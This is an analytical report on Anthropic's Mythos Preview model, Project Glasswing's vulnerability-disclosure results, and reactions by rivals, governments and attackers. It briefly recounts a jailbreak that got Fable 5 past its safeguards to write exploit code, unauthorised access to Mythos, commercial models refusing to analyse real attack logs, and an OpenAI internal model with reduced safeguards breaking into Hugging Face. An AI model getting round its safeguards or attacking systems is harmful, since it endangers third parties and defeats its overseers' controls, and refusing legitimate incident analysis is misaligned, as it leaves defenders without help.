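The rehearsal argument also gained some support because Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, much as OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with partners. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic consciously followed that example. Many of Anthropic's partners owned the software at risk and could fix it, while OpenAI's partners could study GPT-2's effects but do little to prevent them.

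## What Anthropic announced about Mythos Preview and what defenders did with it

The public first heard of Claude Mythos through an accidental leak. On 26 March 2026 the magazine Fortune told Anthropic that a draft blog post about the model and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files were in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a line describing the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and blamed human error for the leak.

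After the leak, Anthropic could no longer withhold Mythos without the public knowing it existed. If it had said nothing more, software makers would have had only a leaked draft to justify urgent work. Anthropic would probably have announced the model even without the leak, though the leak may have affected the timing. The draft already had a publication date, and it set out a plan to give selected organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

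### From the announcement to a general release

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

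Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and thought some might be careless about who used them, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. It also said it would not offer models of this class to everyone until it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working attacks and chain them together.

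Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

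On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking and certain other subjects, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. When it released the model on 9 June, it called its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a technique that defeated the safeguards across the board, although the UK AI Security Institute,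 a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one. The safeguards may therefore have been nearly ready on 2 June, but readers who took the warning literally had good reason to be surprised by the release a week later.

American export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models for most of the rest of June. Since then, Anthropic has withheld only the less guarded version of its model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that only vetted partners could use the next release of that version, Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a larger programme that other security professionals could apply to join.

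### What defenders found and fixed

On 22 May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two ratings, in their own software. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Outsiders could not work out the number because security researchers usually wait up to 90 days before publishing details of a flaw.

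The record for open-source software is more complete because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures and noted that "disclosed" means reported privately to the maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) last updated the count on 2 November. The later figures include flaws that other Claude models found, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

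| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while maintainers patched about 100. Maintainers were fixing roughly 3 percent of the open flaws each month, less than the 5 percent that the first section's worked example assumed for a laboratory that stayed silent.

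The true rate is probably higher. Some maintainers fix a flaw without telling anyone, and many of the reports were recent. Maintainers also seem to have fixed the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14 percent), but only about 2 percent of the others.

After about five months, an outside audit, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared the dashboard's headline figures with Anthropic's ledger, a public list that tracks individual flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates (Anthropic,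 *About this dashboard*, 2026). The early claims about thousands of serious flaws should therefore be discounted somewhat, especially where they relied on the model's own ratings.

### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

A model can search code continuously, but people still have to check most of what it finds. An outside security firm tries to reproduce each possible flaw and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Six firms do this work for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or about one in six, and confirmed 6,009.

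Only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers came through these firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the same independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real ones were still waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

The maintainers have even less capacity. Many are volunteers, and AI tools had flooded them with worthless bug reports before Project Glasswing began. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

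A patched flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a disclosed Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

While a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue to be reported, an attacker may find it independently, as other defenders have. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the start-up Aisle found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

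Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Claude Security, a new scanning tool, ran on Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. In about the first three weeks of May, business customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic's own scans had found. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies repairing their own software without having to go through a volunteer. The shortage of people able to make repairs therefore seems to have mattered more than the quality of the model, although the two figures may cover flaws of different severity.

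This limits what an announcement can do. An alarmed company can move engineers from new features to repairs, but a volunteer who already has more reports than time has no staff to reassign. Money could help, yet Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits for using the model as it gave to open-source organisations. Its donations come to less than $800 per flaw it had reported by November. The comparison is rough because partners can also use the credits to write patches, though the credits don't give maintainers more time.

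### Was the warning accurate?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie thought in April that Anthropic was right to hold the model back, but that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". *Mythos and Cybersecurity* noted that Anthropic had published how often human experts agreed with the model's severity ratings but not how often it raised false alarms. Schneier and Lie saw no reason to believe that Mythos was unique. They also doubted that about 50 organisations could stand in for the many specialists who understand medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software, where an attacker with the right expertise might use such a model very effectively.

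In May, Anthropic partly answered the question about false alarms. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent deserved one of those ratings. That would be a good result for most software tools that search for flaws, but the reviewers had concentrated on the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The model did much worse on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. It reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity.

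Schneier was harsher in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and found something "fishy" about how few flaws anyone had patched. The shortage of reviewers and maintainers explains much of that low number. His complaint about missing details was fair, and Garrity's audit later found discrepancies in the details that Anthropic did publish.

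Other critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test the claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who said the story "smells overhyped to me" and asked how much people had helped the model. Marcus thought the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic said, and recommended a supporting analysis by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity. But he called the decision not to release the model admirable, and argued that the public should not have to depend on the restraint of individual chief executives.

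The UK AI Security Institute provided some of the missing evidence within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges in the institute's April tests. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. The institute cautioned that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

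A newer version did better a month later, completing the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI attributes some of the public disagreement to this difference between versions. People who said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos were often citing tests of an earlier version of Mythos than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

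The best-known evidence that the model was not unique came from Aisle, which reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, Aisle did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when searching a large body of code, and its researchers accepted that writing working attacks might require a model like Mythos. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, says in *Mythos* that few models can find the showcased flaws without very strong hints.

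Larger public models came closer. *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes Vidoc Security's tests with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which found that the main building blocks were already on sale and that the hard part was making them work reliably. Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos, similarly found that other leading models spotted many of the same flaws but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could use them.

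Mythos clearly stood out at that last step. ExploitBench is an academic test in which models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program for 21 of the flaws. The next-best model did so for two, and needed specially built software. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results. One of them had discussed a method of attack with a colleague and dismissed it as too complicated, but Mythos carried it out without any public instructions.

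The evidence more strongly supports Anthropic's warning about the model's ability to write attacks than its suggestion of a leap in finding flaws. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite human researchers, but the model did not find any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI suspects that discoveries surged partly because companies suddenly spent so much money looking for flaws.

If public models could already find many of these flaws, attackers could use those models to look for them too, so repairs were more urgent than Anthropic made them sound. Anthropic would also have had less reason to withhold Mythos, and the main remaining reason would be its ability to write attacks.

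### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to advertise a frighteningly capable model. By the time it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion and confidentially filed to go public, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*. The leaked files that revealed Mythos also included plans for a retreat in the English countryside where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude features.

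Anthropic also probably lost fewer sales than the announcement implied. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so Anthropic might have held it back for a while anyway. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing partners would also pay for the model, at two and a half times the price Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic on X that the company had had models of this class since February but had not made them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

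Amodei was defending his company's record, and some of those four months would have gone on ordinary testing. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model in April. If so, Anthropic had less of a lead to give up. Still, a company that sells access to its best model loses something when it keeps that model from most customers while a rival catches up. OpenAI gave up no sales when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, so Anthropic's decision was the costlier signal. Anthropic may well have both believed its warning and enjoyed the publicity, so the outside tests are better evidence than anyone's reading of its motives.

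### Restricted access and publicity

Much of what Project Glasswing achieved, including finding 10,000 flaws in partners' software and Mozilla's 271 fixes, came from restricted access, which does not require an announcement. Partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April and could have continued under confidentiality agreements, at least until somebody leaked the programme.

Anthropic's examples of faster patching come from three of its partners. It cites a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and similar increases at Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations using Mythos had entered in public records. The total was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Those organisations had the model and the money to use it, so the increase is weak evidence of how the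 news affected everyone else.

Anthropic's private discussions with the government, rather than its public announcement, may have prompted the banks' reaction. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the head of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, held an urgent meeting with the chief executives of the largest banks to make sure that they were preparing, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions".

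The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks three days later, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. The announcement is a more likely cause of those two meetings, though private contacts between central banks could also explain them. None of the meetings is evidence that a bank repaired anything, and the flaws Anthropic had described were in general software rather than in banks' own systems.

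Companies outside Project Glasswing are a better test of the announcement's effect, since they had only the news to act on. Anthropic says the project prompted many of them to scan their own code with public models, but has not said how many. The best available figure is the 2,100 patches made with Claude Security. That tool came out a few weeks after the announcement, when potential customers had just read that attackers would soon have something like Mythos. Some of them would surely have bought a new security product anyway, so the publicity accounts for only part of the total.

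Surveys add less evidence than they seem to. The consultancy BCG found that more than 80 percent of about 300 security chiefs were still increasing their budgets into 2027, but it appears to have surveyed them in March, before the announcement. In a June poll of 141 professionals at a security conference in London, reported by DIGIT, 86 percent expected systems such as Mythos to speed up attackers so much that organisations would have to patch faster, but 68 percent were not confident that their own organisation had the resources to do so. They had evidently heard the warning, but many of them, like the open-source maintainers, were short of people to deal with the danger.

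Publicity did let outsiders check Anthropic's figures, which a confidential programme would not have allowed. Anthropic had promised in April to report on its progress within 90 days. After it published figures, Garrity's audit showed how few flaws had been fixed and how often Claude overrated their severity. That helps people who must decide whether to spend money on finding more flaws or fixing known ones.

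Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Suppose attackers would otherwise have had to wait nine months for one. By the first section's formula, if publicity raised the repair rate by a fifth, the announcement did more good than harm only if it shortened that wait by less than a month and a half. If publicity doubled the rate, the limit would be four and a half months. The smaller limit seems more realistic for open-source software, because maintainers had so little time to spare.

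## How rivals, governments and attackers responded to the Mythos announcement

An announcement can shorten attackers' wait for a dangerous model only if somebody reacts to it. In the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, OpenAI gave selected defenders a similar model, and Chinese companies raised money and unveiled competing tools. In the same period, the American government briefly forced two newer Anthropic models off the market, and attackers used AI more. Some of these developments would have happened without the announcement.

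The fair comparison is with silent withholding, in which Anthropic would have built the same model and given the same partners access under confidentiality agreements. A reaction is an effect of the announcement only if it would have been weaker, later or absent in that case. What people were already doing before April is usually better evidence on this than the reasons they gave afterwards.

Two other dates limit what the announcement can have caused. Fortune had reported on the leaked draft 12 days before the announcement, so attentive rivals already had a description of the model. On 9 June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which let anyone see what a model of this class could do, apart from the hacking that its safeguards blocked. If Anthropic would have released Fable 5 that day regardless, the announcement gave rivals about nine weeks' extra notice that such a model was possible. By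 the previous section's estimate, speeding rivals up by nine weeks would outweigh a one-fifth rise in the repair rate but not a doubling.

Nine weeks is only a rough upper limit, because rivals also learned in April that an American company would share its best model only with organisations it chose. That news could have motivated them more than the model's test scores did, especially in China.

### OpenAI's model was already under way

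OpenAI released its restricted model within days of the announcement, far too soon to have trained it in response. Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies. Axios added this to its 7 April story in an undated update, so the source may have spoken after the announcement, but a model that takes months to build would already have been under way. OpenAI also planned to offer the model through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it was already running. The announcement may still have influenced the release date and the publicity.

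Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. He said this was one reason to speak publicly, because security staff needed to know what was coming. If OpenAI's model was as similar as the source said, even six months was too long an estimate. That would strengthen the case for warning defenders and reduce the risk of tipping off OpenAI.

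### How China reacted

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of reactions from April, found few observers loudly doubting the model's abilities. A pseudonymous author in the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to describe the threat while withholding the model. An anonymous security researcher said the main danger was that future attackers would need much less skill, and thought it made sense to let large companies test their own systems first. Another outlet, Founder Park, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from companies that shared its values.

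Chinese analysts at the consulting firm IDC objected that Chinese companies could not use Mythos to look for software flaws. Chinese banks, hospitals and government offices use much of the open-source software in which the model had found flaws. The analysts somewhat overstated the harm, because anyone can install a fix once the maintainers publish it. They were right about the software that Chinese companies write for themselves, which those companies could not check with Mythos. Restricted access caused this disadvantage, but Chinese companies knew about it so early only because Anthropic had announced the programme.

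At a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. American officials told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Publicity clearly caused the request, since the think tank had to know about Mythos to ask for it. The request itself did little harm, though it alarmed the National Security Council in Washington.

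The strongest evidence that the announcement spurred a rival concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had funded entirely from his personal wealth. In mid-2026 it raised $7.4 billion from outside investors at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Three sources familiar with Liang's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa of The Information that the April preview of Mythos had changed his mind about outside funding. Their account is better evidence than timing alone, and they had no obvious reason to credit an American competitor. DeepSeek would probably have needed outside money eventually because the cost of competing was rising quickly, so the announcement may have brought the fundraising forward by months without being the only reason for it.

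The Chinese security company 360 made a bolder claim with weaker evidence. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, unveiled Tulongfeng, a tool that searches software for flaws, and presented it as the Chinese Mythos. He said such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, Zhou claimed that the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. Many of the others may not have been checked yet. Zhou also admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent less capable than the best American ones, and said 360 made up for this by combining models with human expertise and automated tools.

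360 was already building AI to find software flaws when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 24 April, 17 days after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported that 360 had "in recent months" described an AI agent that had uncovered close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. The announcement therefore probably had more effect on how 360 marketed Tulongfeng than on its decision to build it.

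Flaws that Chinese companies find may also help the Chinese state carry out attacks. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said that elite security research in China goes to state intelligence agencies, and that this gives China an advantage over democratic countries. If so, some of the flaws that tools like Tulongfeng find could reach Chinese intelligence officers before the software's makers fix them.

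### What Chinese models could do by December

In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute made the forecast plausible. In July the institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview followed four to seven months after 7 April, it would arrive between early August and early November.

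That estimate could be too early, because the institute compared models by release date and Mythos Preview never had a general release. Chinese laboratories have often caught up partly through distillation, training a model on another model's answers, and they cannot easily distil a model they cannot use. Founder Park predicted in April that this would hurt laboratories trailing the leaders. By early December the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, but the American models had improved a good deal since April, so a Chinese model could trail them and still match what Mythos Preview could do in the spring. It is less clear whether one also matches Mythos Preview at writing attacks, where it stood out most.

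Chinese models were good enough for serious security work. In July an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey reports that its staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later identified the main source of the attack as one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

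Chinese models can also be very cheap. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude staff and the other costs of a real attack. The largest models are hard to run privately, though. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, published its Kimi K3 for download in July but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

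Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Later that month, Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any visible official scrutiny. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what China would do with a model as dangerous as Mythos. One put the chance of a restricted release like Project Glasswing at 65 percent. Another thought the most likely outcome, at 45 percent, was that the state would keep the model for itself and outsiders would hear only rumours.

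Chinese officials may have learned from the public announcement how valuable such a model was, then told nobody about their own. This is a guess, but if true, it would be an awkward result for Anthropic. Mythos was probably one of several influences on Chinese regulators, since Xi Jinping had his own reasons to raise AI safety and Chinese laboratories were starting to keep more models closed for commercial reasons.

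### Washington's export controls

Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, before most of the public knew about Mythos Preview. Just Security reported that in the spring the Trump administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to the model and was considering a system for vetting new models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order allowing companies to volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of security checks before release.

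Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not give specific details of the danger.

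The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Dario Amodei had dismissed the problem as minor and refused to fix it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one anonymous source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this with the company, so the suspicion is only a possible motive.

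Anthropic later tested the examples in Amazon's report on other models. Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so its claims needed independent support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

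Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories from the security industry, and Axios soon counted nearly 150 (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that the order took useful tools from defenders while Chinese laboratories, only months behind, kept improving theirs. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (quoted in Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, 2026).

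That argument weakens their complaint, because defenders lose less when the government removes a tool that has good substitutes. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos in the first place.

The direct loss to defenders was probably modest. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and its safeguards had already blocked much security work. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so Project Glasswing's members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. But customers were frustrated to lose tools without warning just as Anthropic was trying to widen access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

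The order may have done more lasting harm by changing what laboratories are willing to sell. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Other experts feared that laboratories would remove security skills from their models to avoid similar orders.

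On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order of 2 June still allowed companies to decline to take part, but after these two cases a company might not have felt free to do so.

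The April announcement contributed to the controls only indirectly. The government acted after a public release and a specific Amazon report, and it had learned about the model's abilities in private. However, Anthropic had spent two months telling the public how dangerous such a model would be without good safeguards. When it then described a jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, Sacks could accuse it of abandoning its principles. If Anthropic had withheld the model silently, it would have faced the same report but had fewer public warnings to reconcile with its response.

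### What attackers did

A handful of users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) added that they had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating whether they got in through an outside supplier.

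The date suggests that publicity attracted this group to the model. But the leak had already made Mythos famous among people who follow AI, and the weakness at the supplier would have existed without any announcement. A silent programme with about 50 member organisations might have attracted fewer curious outsiders, but a spy service that learned of it could have got in unnoticed. The forum users apparently did no damage, so their access is better evidence that restricted access can fail than that the announcement helped attackers.

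More attackers turned to AI in the autumn. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

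A rise in attacks after April was to be expected whether or not criminals paid attention to Anthropic, because open models were becoming better and cheaper. The rise is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic's warning created an attention hazard like the one in the al-Qaeda files, where American officials' remarks drew the group's attention to anthrax. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had predicted a rise in an open letter on 27 August, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covered. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months "as models around the world become increasingly capable".

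Improving models explain the rise in attacks better than attention to Mythos does. If news of Mythos had been enough to send criminals to AI tools, attacks should have risen in April and May, since models then on sale could already find many flaws. The British centre dated the rise from September, after Chinese laboratories had published stronger open models over the summer. Attackers were also using AI long before the news of Mythos. In 2025, Chinese state hackers used an Anthropic coding tool against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases.

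The publicity could have drawn in attackers slowly. Someone who read about Mythos in April might have spent the summer learning to use AI agents, or waited until a good model became cheap. Even then, the announcement would be only one of several possible causes, because the publicity around Fable 5 in June, the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the open letter in August also showed criminals what AI could do. Better evidence would be a count of how many attackers were new to hacking, or private messages in which they explained what had drawn them to it. Zawahiri left a message of this kind, but nobody has published an equivalent from a criminal inspired by Mythos.

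### Did any state hold back?

There is no public evidence that a government called off or scaled down an attack because of Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, since governments rarely admit to being deterred and an attack that never happens leaves little trace. But there was also little reason to expect deterrence, because an attacker has to believe that somebody will use the capability in reply, and Anthropic had offered the model for defence.

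According to The Decoder, Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, framed the contest with Mythos as a cyber version of nuclear deterrence. Zhou, who had security products to sell, concluded that China needed a comparable weapon of its own. The known Chinese reactions were to ask for the model, raise money and build alternatives, as a rival would if it felt behind.

Just Security suggested that fear of American hacking models would give China more reason to negotiate, perhaps at the summit between Trump and Xi planned for May. ChinaTalk reports that limits on AI did come up there. Both governments had other reasons to discuss the subject, and discussing limits is not the same as adopting them. But diplomats cannot negotiate over a capability that one side has never heard of, so a government could use a public announcement to encourage negotiations even if it deterred nobody.

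### How much time withholding buys

Commey's model shows why the speed of these rivals matters. If a group finds a substitute for the withheld model at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is exp(−*λt*). The baseline waits given in the first section correspond to a *λ* of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the chance that a group still has no substitute is 39 percent for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. Withholding the model therefore has less effect on both groups as time passes, and its effect on adversaries fades faster.

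The signatories of Stamos's letter thought that the Chinese government probably had better models than the published ones, and so might already have a substitute for Mythos. If it did, withholding Mythos would help only against other attackers, particularly opportunists.

Commey compares four policies: permanent restriction, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, immediate publication of a downloadable model with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Commey also tests 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction is the best policy in 25 percent of the cases where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and in 13 percent of those where they find them fastest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose,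 so they indicate the direction of the effect rather than the probability that a policy is right.

Early access helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory releases the model to everyone. Let *μ* be the yearly rate at which chosen defenders finish, and *τ* the length of their head start in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

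*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

In Commey's baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so a defender takes 4.8 months on average. The table shows the formula's results for the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and for a full year.

| Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Defender finishes within a nine-week head start | Defender finishes within a one-year head start |
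|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (Commey's baseline) | 33% | 70% |
| 6 months | 30% | 55% |
| 3 months | 26% | 38% |

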